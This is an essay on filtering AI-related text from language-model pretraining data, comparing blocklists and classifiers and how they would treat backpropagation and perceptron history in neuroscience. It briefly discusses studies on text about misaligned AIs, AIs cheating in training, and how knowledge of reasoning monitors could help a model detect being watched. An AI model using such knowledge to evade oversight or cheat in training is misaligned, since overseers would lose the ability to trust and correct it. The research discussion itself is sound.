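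Filtering out AI discourse also has a drawback even if the filter makes no mistakes, because it removes much of what people have written about which AI actions are harmful and why. Tice and colleagues say their filtered model was probably ignorant of these considerations. Such a model might be less likely to cheat on a training task, having never read about AIs that do, but it would also know less about why its developers object to cheating. It would be a poor assistant for AI safety research too. The documents about well-behaved AIs avoid this problem, since many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

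Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out some kinds of text. Detailed descriptions of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning, for example, could help a model detect when somebody is watching. This is closer to the self-knowledge reason for filtering, and it requires removing much less than all text about AI.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the added documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

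On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The effect mostly disappeared on other tests. The copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs differed clearly on only two of seven tests of chat behaviour, and on one of those the bad-AI copy behaved better. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of text. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

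OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AIs in the text behave. If so, removing text about misaligned AIs could do some harm. But the experiment added text late in training and removed nothing, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering. It still weakens the assumption that the drop from 45% to 31% would carry over to a current model in use.

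### Document classifiers

A blocklist is best at removing particular facts, names and events. Filters that use a trained model can remove more abstract ideas or viewpoints, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors might exploit alignment methods. They do it by comparing each document with examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, describe the usual procedure, which developers mostly use to pick out well-written pages. A filter for AI text would have the same steps:

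1. Collect two sets of examples, one of AI text and one of everything else.
2. Convert each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Nait Saada and colleagues used a small language model that produces 384 numbers per document.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the vectors. This multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights that best separate the two sets.
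4. Score every document in the corpus and remove those above the threshold.

If the training sets are the same size and the classifier is as good as it could possibly be, the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_AI(x) / (p_AI(x) + p_other(x))

Here p_AI(x) is the probability of drawing document x from the kind of text in the AI examples, and p_other(x) is the probability of drawing it from the other kind. The score depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. A document that is four times as likely in the AI kind as in the other scores 4/5, or 0.8, and one that is equally likely in both scores 0.5.

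Boundary documents tend to end up in the middle for this reason. A simplified classifier that looks at four words shows how. Suppose that "network" is eight times as common in the AI examples as in the others, "training" three times as common, "monkey" a quarter as common and "cortex" a twelfth as common. If the words occur independently, their ratios multiply:

| Words in the document | Ratio | Score |
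|---|---|---|
| network, training | 8 × 3 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| network, training, cortex | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| network, training, cortex, monkey | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 |

All three documents could contain the same explanation of how an artificial network learns. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the one that mentions a monkey and removes the other two. Real classifiers use thousands of features and some context, but a paper on a model of the visual cortex still contains strong evidence both that it is about AI and that it is about neuroscience.

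The classifier uses vocabulary because vocabulary is usually enough to separate the examples, and training can exploit any difference between the two sets. If one set contains machine-learning papers and the other contains recipes and football reports, the word "gradient" can separate them. Nothing in the procedure favours a subtler distinction, such as whether the network in a paper is a tool or a theory. Nait Saada and colleagues found something similar with writing quality. Their classifiers measured something closer to similarity of style or subject than to general quality.

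The remedy is to include difficult documents in the training examples, labelled according to the chosen rule. A classifier trained on several thousand connectionist papers marked "keep" should give such papers low scores, or high scores if they were marked "remove". If the examples don't settle how to label these papers, they score near the middle. In Zhou and colleagues' search for AI papers, the classifier trained on nursing and agriculture did far worse on computer science, a field from which it had no labelled examples.

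Some subjects are easier to separate than others. Marosi and Antal filtered three of them out of web text with a simple classifier that used short runs of characters or words from the first 512 tokens of each document. By changing only the threshold, they could reduce Chinese text to 1% of its original amount and text about the programming language Rust to 3%, but astronomy only to 10%. Chinese has its own script and Rust its own syntax, whereas astronomers mostly write in ordinary English. Text about artificial neural networks would presumably be harder to separate from brain science than astronomy is from the rest of the web. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens would also miss an explanation of backpropagation later in a document.

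A classifier's score can be read as the probability that a document is about AI only if the corpus has about the same share of AI documents as the training set. The classifier in the example learned from equal numbers of both kinds, so a score of 0.96 meant the document was 24 times as likely to come from the AI set as from the other. In a corpus where 1% of documents are about AI, the odds are 24 to 99, so a document with that score has only about a 20% chance of being about AI.

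A score also doesn't measure how much a model would learn from a document. *DETER* (2026) filters out medical text and also trains models against the most medical part of it. It warns that the highest-scoring documents are not necessarily the most useful for training against. Likewise, a press release full of AI terms might score 0.99 but explain nothing, while a cognitive science handout that derives a learning rule might score 0.3.

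### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* combined the two methods to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers built the blocklist by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that contained such knowledge. They then had the model check that each term, by itself, was relevant to biological risk. To exclude terms common in ordinary biology, they kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risky papers. This left 6,178 terms.

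About 8.4% of pretraining documents contained two or more of these terms and went to a classifier. The rest stayed in the corpus. The classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model, further trained on 198,184 examples, including risky papers, ordinary biology papers and web pages that Llama had labelled. Since risky knowledge can turn up outside journals, the researchers also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scored above the threshold, the whole document was removed.

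On a test set of papers, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When the test also included web pages, precision fell to 44%, so more than half of the documents the blocklist caught should have stayed in the corpus. The classifier was meant to keep those documents. Even the most thorough version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The threshold strongly affected how many flagged documents the classifier kept. In the final stage of training, which used a large collection of scientific papers, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. A threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of all documents, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Nearly a third of the documents that reached the classifier therefore scored between the two thresholds. The researchers chose 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

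The low threshold led to some odd removals. Random samples of removed documents included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from copying. Only the first two mention a virus. The researchers acknowledge that their false-positive rate is probably high and that they looked at only a small sample.

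Filtering seems to have done little harm to the models' general performance. The average on general tests was 55.5% with the blocklist alone and 57.4% with the classifier added throughout, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. On multiple-choice questions about risky biology, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to about 35% with either filter. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed kind of text, although they could still use such knowledge when a prompt supplied it. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage. However, general tests contain few questions about any one specialty, so similar scores after an AI filter would not show that the filter had spared neuroscience.

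The pipeline would solve only half of the problem with brain science, because the classifier can restore documents that the blocklist wrongly caught but cannot find those that the blocklist missed. If Tice and colleagues' blocklist came first, the papers with the faulty transformer and the surgical robot would go on to the classifier, which would probably keep them. The paper about connections and their share of the error would never reach the classifier. Overall recall is the blocklist's recall multiplied by the share of caught targets that the classifier removes. If the blocklist catches 60% of the targets and the classifier removes 95% of those, overall recall is 57%.

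Using a keyword list to choose which documents go to a classifier suits the narrow rule fairly well, because most AI discourse mentions AI by name somewhere. Under the broad rule, the list would need common words such as "weights", "units" and "error", and would match so many documents that it would be of little use. Running a small classifier over everything would be simpler.

### Testing a classifier

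Chen and colleagues compared six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, then ran a classifier over the whole corpus. The method that needed the least compute measured the density of names from a list in each document. Another counted words and pairs of words. Two methods compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text predicted a document. The last two used language models to classify documents. One was a small model trained on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counts as harmful.

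The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated two sets. Claude answered harmless science questions for one, and a version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions about weapons for the other. Sonnet with the written description scored highest on these documents, at 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The small trained model scored 0.94.

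The ranking changed on the real corpus. The filter described earlier, which used the small model alone, cut the trained model's advantage over guessing on weapons questions by about a third. When Sonnet rechecked what the small model had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the generated ones. They also suggest that a short description may convey a subtle idea of harm less well than many labelled examples do.

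The same could easily happen with an AI filter. Chen and colleagues propose extending their method to research papers that explain how an AI could deceive its overseers or cheat in training, and a language model could produce thousands of convincing examples in an afternoon. But the model's neuroscience examples would probably be typical passages about neurons and synapses, which almost any classifier could distinguish from text about chatbots. A few hundred real papers and textbook chapters from the boundary between the two subjects, labelled by people under a stated rule, would be a much better test.

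## What happens to explanations of backpropagation?

Gradient descent requires calculating which way to change each weight. This is easy for a single unit, because its output can be compared directly with the target, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. A network with several layers also has units in the middle that have no targets, and backpropagation calculates how much each of them contributed to the final error. Developers train essentially all current language models with it. A psychologist helped to make it famous, and neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the brain does anything similar, so explanations of it appear throughout both literatures.

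The smallest useful example has two units in a row. Both are linear, meaning that they multiply their input by a weight and pass on the result.

1. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the first unit outputs 0.5. The second weight is 0.8, so the network outputs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
2. The target is 1. The loss, a measure of the error, is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.
3. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second weight multiplies 0.5, so its gradient is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30.
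4. To reach the first unit, the −0.6 travels back through the second weight and becomes −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its gradient is also −0.48.
5. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.048 and 0.03, to 0.548 and 0.83.

The network now outputs 0.548 × 0.83 = 0.455, and the loss falls to 0.149. Step 4, which gives the method its name, applies the chain rule from school calculus. A deeper network repeats this step for every layer back to the input.

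### The same numbers in three vocabularies

A programming tutorial might explain the calculation like this: "Neural networks learn by backpropagation. Ours outputs 0.4 instead of 1, a loss of 0.18. The gradients are −0.48 and −0.30, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become 0.548 and 0.83."

Neuroscientists call the same problem credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to working out which moves won a game of chess. A paper on credit assignment in the cortex might have this passage: "In our simulation, the lower cell fired at 0.5 and drove the upper cell to 0.4, well short of 1. The shortfall of 0.6 came back through a feedback synapse of strength 0.8 and reached the lower cell's dendrite as 0.48. Each forward synapse grew by a tenth of the signal at its cell times the activity feeding it, to 0.548 and 0.83." (Dendrites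 are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs.)

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering something, such as a rocket, at the lowest cost. A textbook on it might include this exercise: "Let x₁ = u₀x₀ and x₂ = u₁x₁, with x₀ = 1. Choose the controls u₀ and u₁ to minimise J = ½(x₂ − 1)². At u = (0.5, 0.8) the costates are λ₂ = x₂ − 1 = −0.6 and λ₁ = u₁λ₂ = −0.48. Hence ∂J/∂u₀ = λ₁x₀ = −0.48 and ∂J/∂u₁ = λ₂x₁ = −0.30, and a step of 0.1 gives u = (0.548, 0.83)." A costate is the rate at which the final cost J changes with the state at an earlier moment, which is what step 4 computes.

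The table compares the three rules with the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used, in which "neural networks" was one of the most frequent triggers.

| Passage | Blocklist | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Remove | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Cortex paper | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Control textbook | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

A document classifier's behaviour is harder to predict. One trained to distinguish machine-learning papers from papers on nursing and agriculture, like the one Zhou and colleagues trained, might give the control exercise a high score, because nursing papers rarely describe minimising a cost by following its gradient. The cortex passage would probably get a middling score. If a blocklist ran first, it would pass only the tutorial to the classifier.

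A language model labeling passages under the broad rule could follow the arithmetic, but it would also have to take into account the words "in our simulation". If the words were "in our recordings", the passage would describe living cells and the rule would keep it, even though a model would be trained on the same calculation in either case.

Searching for the method's name also works badly. Newswise (1997) carried an announcement of an experiment on living neurons in which weakening a cell's output synapse also weakened the synapses on its input side. The physiologists "purposely" named the effect "back propagation", hoping it might be part of how a real brain runs the algorithm. A keyword list containing that phrase would flag text about their electrode recordings, while one containing only the modern spelling, "backpropagation", would miss the most famous paper on the subject, which hyphenates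 the word.

### How backpropagation entered psychology

That paper is *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a four-page letter to *Nature* about "networks of neurone-like units". David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked at an institute for cognitive science, and Geoffrey Hinton worked in a computer science department. Their procedure is the one in the example, except that each unit passes the sum of its inputs through a curved function.

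One of their demonstrations helps explain why psychologists took an interest. They drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and turned them into 104 facts about who was whose aunt, father, niece and so on. They trained a network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and it then got the other four right. They gave the network no explicit information about nationality or generation, but one of the units between input and output learned to separate the English from the Italians, and another learned to track which generation a person belonged to. In the older perceptron, people had to fix such intermediate features by hand.

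Also in 1986, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work subtitled "Explorations in the Microstructure of Cognition". The first volume contains the longer chapter on backpropagation that Rumelhart and colleagues cite in their letter. The books explain memory, reading and grammar through many simple units working together, whereas earlier theories had relied on explicit rules. This approach, usually known as connectionism, is still a standard part of cognitive science. A chapter on how children learn the past tense can therefore include two pages explaining how a network learns from its errors.

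The letter itself is an awkward case for the middle rule. It presents a general procedure and tests it on small puzzles, which looks like engineering, and it describes the procedure as "not a plausible model of learning in brains". The chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* explains the same algorithm as part of a theory of the mind, so the rule would probably keep it. Tice and colleagues' blocklist would presumably discard both texts, since they probably contain the words "neural networks".

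A filter that works on whole documents can also remove unrelated text. One scanned copy of the letter by Rumelhart and colleagues includes the end of an article on amino acids in fossils and the start of a study of kittens' eyesight, because the journal printed them on the same pages as the letter.

### Does the brain do anything like it?

Francis Crick wrote a chapter for *Parallel Distributed Processing*, but three years later, in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he judged most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Many neuroscientists have since doubted that a brain could run backpropagation.

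In the worked example, the correct change to the first weight depends on the 0.8, the strength of a different connection further along. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) sets out the usual objections to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. A synapse in the cortex seems to respond only to the two cells it joins, and perhaps to chemicals that the brain releases over a wide area. The error needs a return path exactly as strong as the forward one, and although many cortical connections run in both directions, their strengths don't match precisely. The first unit must also store its 0.5 until the error arrives, which requires separate forward and backward phases, but the brain runs continuously.

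Researchers have responded by dropping one requirement or another. In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, errors return through connections with fixed random strengths. Suppose the return connection in the example has a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The first unit then receives −0.18, the weights become 0.518 and 0.83, and the output rises to 0.430 instead of 0.455. The output still improves, but more slowly, and over many steps the forward weights tend to align with the random return weights. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) instead describes a method for making the two paths match. In this method, random fluctuations in the cells' activity reveal where connections are unequal, so distant synapses can align without communicating directly.

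Predictive coding is an older theory of perception in which each area of the cortex tries to predict the activity of another and passes on its errors. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) explain how close it comes to backpropagation in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. A predictive coding network lets its units settle before any weight changes. In the example, with the output held at the target of 1, the middle unit moves from 0.5 to about 0.793, which minimises the sum of the squared errors at both units. The remaining errors are 0.366 at the output and 0.293 at the middle unit, compared with 0.6 and 0.48 in backpropagation. The error spreads backwards in the same ratio of 0.8 in both methods, but the weight changes differ and the new output is about 0.439. If the network calculates its errors from the original 0.5, the two methods agree exactly.

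In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and three co-authors brought many of these ideas together in a review, *Backpropagation and the Brain*. They suggested that feedback slightly changes a cell's activity, and that this change can serve as the error signal. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) defends a version of this idea that he has worked on since the 1990s. In his version, the same cells first represent a prediction and then, within about a fifth of a second, the outcome. The change between the two is the error, so no cell has to carry it separately.

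Max and colleagues disagree with O'Reilly about whether separate cells carry errors. Their model gives each cortical area one population of cells for representations and another for errors, with connections between areas based on measurements of the macaque visual system. As evidence, they cite cells in mice, monkeys, birds and people that respond to mismatches. O'Reilly objects to models of this kind, arguing that the cortex is too interconnected to keep the two channels apart and that recordings show no significant sign of the separation these models require.

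His own best evidence is a recent experiment on pairs of neurons outside the body. When the experimenters drove both cells at 25 impulses a second and then at 50, the synapse between them grew stronger. The reverse order weakened it, and a steady rate of either 25 or 50 had no net effect. The theory predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the traditional idea that the most active connections strengthen most. But the experimenters imposed the firing rates, so we don't yet know whether real predictions and outcomes produce the same pattern in an animal.

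The most direct evidence that neurons receive individual error signals comes from mice. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes the experiment, which Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues published in February 2026. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a display and gave the mouse a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less. The mice learned to do this within a week, and the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.

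A single reward chemical spread over the whole area could not easily send different signals to the two groups, so this result rules out the simplest alternative. It doesn't show that the cortex calculates its signals as backpropagation does, or that it can pass them back through a long series of areas. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, for instance, trains a layered network using errors that each dendrite computes locally, as the difference between excitation from above and inhibition from its neighbours.

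Others think the comparison has the wrong starting point. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) reports on an MIT team who trained randomly connected units that organise their own learning circuits. Qianli Liao, a team member, points out that engineers design the learning rules of an artificial network, whereas a brain has no outside designer. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), no biologically plausible rule yet matches backpropagation in scale and generality. This is a problem for anyone who expects the brain to use a substitute, although the brain may not need to match backpropagation.

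### What each rule removes

The narrow rule keeps almost all of this text. At most, it would remove a few asides, such as O'Reilly's remark that backpropagation drives learning in transformer-based large language models. A model could learn more about itself from that remark than from anything in the control textbook, because the remark explicitly links backpropagation to language models. The blocklist would discard his entire paper because it contains the word "transformer".

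The middle rule removes tutorials and keeps theories of the brain. It would still leave many explanations of backpropagation in the corpus, because neuroscientists explain the method to compare the brain with it. The McGovern Institute's article describes how artificial networks repeatedly compute an error signal and use it to adjust individual connections. *Local processors*, an article about dendrites, describes an error travelling backwards through the layers to update the parameters. A strict labeller could cut both sentences as explanations of machine learning, while one who judged whole documents by their main subject would keep them.

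The broad rule removes those explanations and much of the research around them:

- the *Parallel Distributed Processing* chapters that describe networks and how they learn
- feedback alignment, and predictive coding wherever an author builds it as a network
- Max and colleagues' model, and the parts of O'Reilly's paper that describe artificial networks
- most of the sceptical literature, since nobody can object to backpropagation in the brain without saying what it is

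If the filter worked passage by passage, the experiments on living cells would stay in the corpus, but much of the reason for doing them would be lost. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, the preprint of Francioni and Harnett's study, opens by noting that backpropagation solves credit assignment in artificial networks and that nobody knows how the brain solves it. If the first half of that comparison were removed, a neuroscientist could still learn from the model that mice stop learning when signals in their dendrites are suppressed, but would get a poor explanation of why anyone had looked there. The model would presumably also be little help in designing the next experiment, since the competing theories make predictions in terms of networks.

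Cutting individual passages therefore makes a large difference for experimental papers, where the explanation of backpropagation often takes up a paragraph or two of the introduction. It makes almost no difference for a theoretical paper like Max and colleagues', which is about the network from the abstract onwards.

### Why the mathematics survives

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* notes that backpropagation is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation. This technique runs through a program's long chain of small operations once to get the answer, then works backwards to find how much a small change at each step would alter that answer. The steps don't have to be units in a network.

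Several of the people who developed backpropagation were working on problems in other fields. In 1960, the aerospace engineer Henry Kelley worked out a gradient method for flight paths. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), a paper on learning in neurons, cites the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, whose title refers to rounding errors and Taylor expansions. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each small rounding error in a long calculation affects the final result, and calculating this requires the same backward pass. Paul Werbos described an early version of backpropagation in 1974, in a Harvard dissertation on prediction in the behavioural sciences. Weather forecasters use a closely related method to trace a forecast's errors back to the measurements it started from.

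The broad rule gives no reason to remove any of this unless the text goes on to discuss artificial neural networks. Extending the rule to every method that sends derivatives backwards through a calculation would also remove optimal control and part of numerical analysis. Even then, calculus and statistics textbooks would still contain the chain rule and gradient descent, and anyone who knows both can derive the five steps of the example in a few lines.

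The broad rule therefore does less to keep a model ignorant of how it learns than one would expect from the amount of neuroscience text it removes. It can remove most statements that networks learn by backpropagation, but it leaves the method itself in the corpus. The control exercise produces the same gradients and new weights as the worked example without connecting the calculation to a brain or a language model.

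## What happens to the history of the perceptron?

The perceptron is almost thirty years older than backpropagation and learns in only one layer, while backpropagation trains networks with many. Most of the people who worked on the perceptron thought they were explaining the brain. Its history appears in psychology textbooks, histories of computing and, since 2024, popular writing about physics.

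### From nerve cells to a machine

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated each nerve cell as a switch. A cell fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fire together and none of its inhibitory inputs does. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of two computes the logical function AND, and lowering the threshold to one gives OR. They design a small net that would produce an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment. The net can't learn, because they assume that its structure never changes. They close with several pages on psychology and psychiatry, but they also point out that such a net, given a tape, can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

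The psychologist Donald Hebb added a theory of learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when two cells are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them grows stronger, so that groups of cells gradually learn to respond to a familiar shape as a unit. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *Perceptron*, describe how a group at IBM tested this in simulated neurons. Their paper, "Tests on a Cell Assembly Theory of the Action of the Brain ...", covers both fields in its title.

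Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, drew on the work of all three men. In *The Perceptron*, published in *Psychological Review*, Rosenblatt (1958) argued that the brain retains what it has seen by forming new connections rather than storing images. He called the perceptron "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Its sensory units form an artificial retina and connect at random to association units. Each association unit fires if its inputs reach a threshold, and its influence on the response units changes with experience.

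Rosenblatt also described the perceptron's limits in a psychologist's terms. It could learn to name the colour of a shape on the left and the form of a shape on the right, but an instruction like "Name the object left of the square" was usually too hard. He compared this to the difficulties of brain-damaged patients studied by the neurologist Kurt Goldstein.

The National Library of Medicine indexes Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron paper under both neuroscience and AI, with the headings "Brain" and "Neural Networks, Computer". It indexes McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper under "Models, Neurological" but gives it no heading for computer networks. A filter that relied on the "Neural Networks, Computer" heading would remove Rosenblatt's paper and keep the earlier one, although the units in artificial neural networks derive from the on/off neurons that McCulloch and Pitts described.

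### The learning rule, and what defeats it

In most of the systems in the 1958 paper, active units simply grow stronger. The rule that textbooks now teach corrects mistakes, a method Rosenblatt analysed in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962). With two inputs it is:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and otherwise y = 0

change in each w = (t − y)x, and change in b = t − y

As before, y is the output and t the target. This is the Rescorla–Wagner formula with an all-or-nothing output and η set to 1. Suppose the perceptron has to learn AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and starts with weights of 2 and 1 and a b of −1:

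| Inputs | Sum | Output | Target | Weights afterwards | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | −2 |

After three corrections, the perceptron gets all four cases right and stops changing. If some set of weights can solve a problem, the rule finds a solution after a finite number of corrections.

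No weights work for exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The four cases require:

1. b ≤ 0, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0
2. w₁ + b > 0, so that the first input alone gives 1
3. w₂ + b > 0, so that the second input alone gives 1
4. w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that both together give 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, which contradicts the fourth condition. *The Perceptron* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Indian Institute of Science, makes the same point with a picture. If the four cases are the corners of a square, the two that need a "yes" are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

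An association unit that fires only when both inputs are on can get around this. The response unit can then compute exclusive-or by giving each input a weight of 1 and the association unit a weight of −2. But Rosenblatt wired his association units at random, so whether a useful one existed depended on chance.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied what such units would need. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points on its retina is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to all the points. Exclusive-or is the case with two points. They knew that networks with more layers could compute it, but nobody yet had a good way to train the earlier layers. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the book led to a pause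 in funding for artificial neural networks.

### The machine that would think

The public first heard of the perceptron in July 1958, when the US Navy, which paid for the research, showed reporters a simulation on an IBM computer. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, Rosenblatt fed in cards with squares on the left or the right, and after 30 or 40 examples the program could tell the two apart. In 100 trials it was right 97% of the time. The *New York Times* reported predictions that later models would recognise people and translate speech, along with Rosenblatt's remark that it was possible in principle to build brains that would be "conscious of their existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes another *Times* headline from that week, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

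In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted a headline from Tulsa, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". But he had helped to prompt such coverage. In the summer 1958 issue of his laboratory's bulletin, he invoked science fiction and announced the coming "birth" of a machine that would recognise its surroundings without human training (Rosenblatt, 1958). The same article explains the anatomy of vision, with a diagram of a brain next to one of a perceptron. The narrow rule would remove the announcement and keep the explanation of anatomy.

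### The cerebellum as a perceptron

As interest in perceptrons as machines faded, two theorists, David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971, described something similar in the cerebellum, the part of the brain at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. Signals entering the cerebellum spread out over a huge number of tiny granule cells, which resemble Rosenblatt's association units. The granule cells' fibres run to large Purkinje cells, which carry the output. Each Purkinje cell also receives one powerful climbing fibre, and both men proposed that its signals train the cell by changing the connections active at that moment. Marr thought these connections would strengthen. Albus thought they would weaken, and experiments in the 1980s found that they did.

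The narrow and middle rules keep both Marr's and Albus's theories of the cerebellum. The broad rule is harder to apply, because Albus compared the cerebellum to a modified perceptron, while Marr wrote about living cells. Read strictly, the rule removes the comparison from Albus's paper and leaves Marr's paper intact, although a model could learn much the same from either. Albus, an engineer, later turned his theory into a controller for robot arms, and the middle rule would remove his papers on the controller.

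### Old words for familiar things

A classifier trained on recent papers learns recent vocabulary, and Rosenblatt's was different:

| Rosenblatt's term | Rough modern equivalent |
|---|---|
| Association units | Hidden units |
| Value of an association unit | Weight |
| Source-set of a response | Units that feed an output |
| Forcing a response | Supplying the correct label |
| Probability of correct generalization | Accuracy on new examples |

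The old terms look like psychology, as do surrounding words such as "stimulus", "retina" and "reinforcement". The abstract of Rosenblatt's paper mentions a nervous system, biophysics, psychology and learning curves. Its only obvious AI term is "perceptron", which Lu et al. left out of their keyword list. By 1962, writers on neighbouring subjects were also using "bionics", "synnoetics" and "intelectronics", which few people today would think to blocklist. CSET's keywords, already weaker on papers from 2010, would probably do much worse on these early papers.

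Tice and colleagues' blocklist might catch the 1958 paper anyway, since the paper's full text contains the phrase "neural network". The paper might also match on robots and consciousness, because its bibliography lists two works by J. T. Culbertson, *Consciousness and Behavior* and "Some Uneconomical Robots".

As with other boundary documents, the remedy is to add labelled examples, in this case from the 1940s to the 1980s. A language model could do much of the labelling, since it can infer from context that a "value" which grows with use is a weight.

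### One chapter under three rules

Modern histories have the opposite problem. They use current terms and are easy to find, but they mix subjects that the rules treat differently. Dobson and Mosteirin's book begins with poems about Rosenblatt, then turns to prose with an introduction of 31 paragraphs. Here are eight of them, in order:

| Subject of the paragraph | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
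| Rosenblatt's death in a boating accident, and the poem a chaplain read at his memorial | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| His last projects, including an attempt to transfer learning between rats | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| ChatGPT, and how transformers learn from context | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| The rivalry between neural networks and AI built on written rules | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| The perceptron as a design for a computer that programs itself | Unclear | Remove | Remove |
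| Psychology's turn from behaviour to cognition, and its use of networks as models | Keep | Keep | Remove in part |
| Predictions about thinking machines, and the perceptron's reputation as a failure | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Rosenblatt's private life and his opposition to the Vietnam War | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The "unclear" entry depends on whether the perceptron was an AI system. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt said that it was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main concern. Lehigh University's *Principles of Neurodynamics*, a library exhibition page about that book, says many consider his machine the first dedicated AI computer. A labeller who agrees with the library would remove much more of the chapter under the narrow rule, so the instructions to labellers should state whether the perceptron counts as AI. For a filter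 aimed at behaviour, I would count predictions about thinking perceptrons as AI discourse, but not explanations of how the perceptron sorted squares.

Even a single paragraph can mix text about AI with other text. The paragraph about Rosenblatt's rat experiments ends by calling the perceptron the origin of today's most advanced computing, so a careful filter would cut that sentence and keep the rest. Under the broad rule, a model could still learn that Rosenblatt wrote a poem, experimented on rats and opposed the war, but the remaining text would do little to explain why he has a biography.

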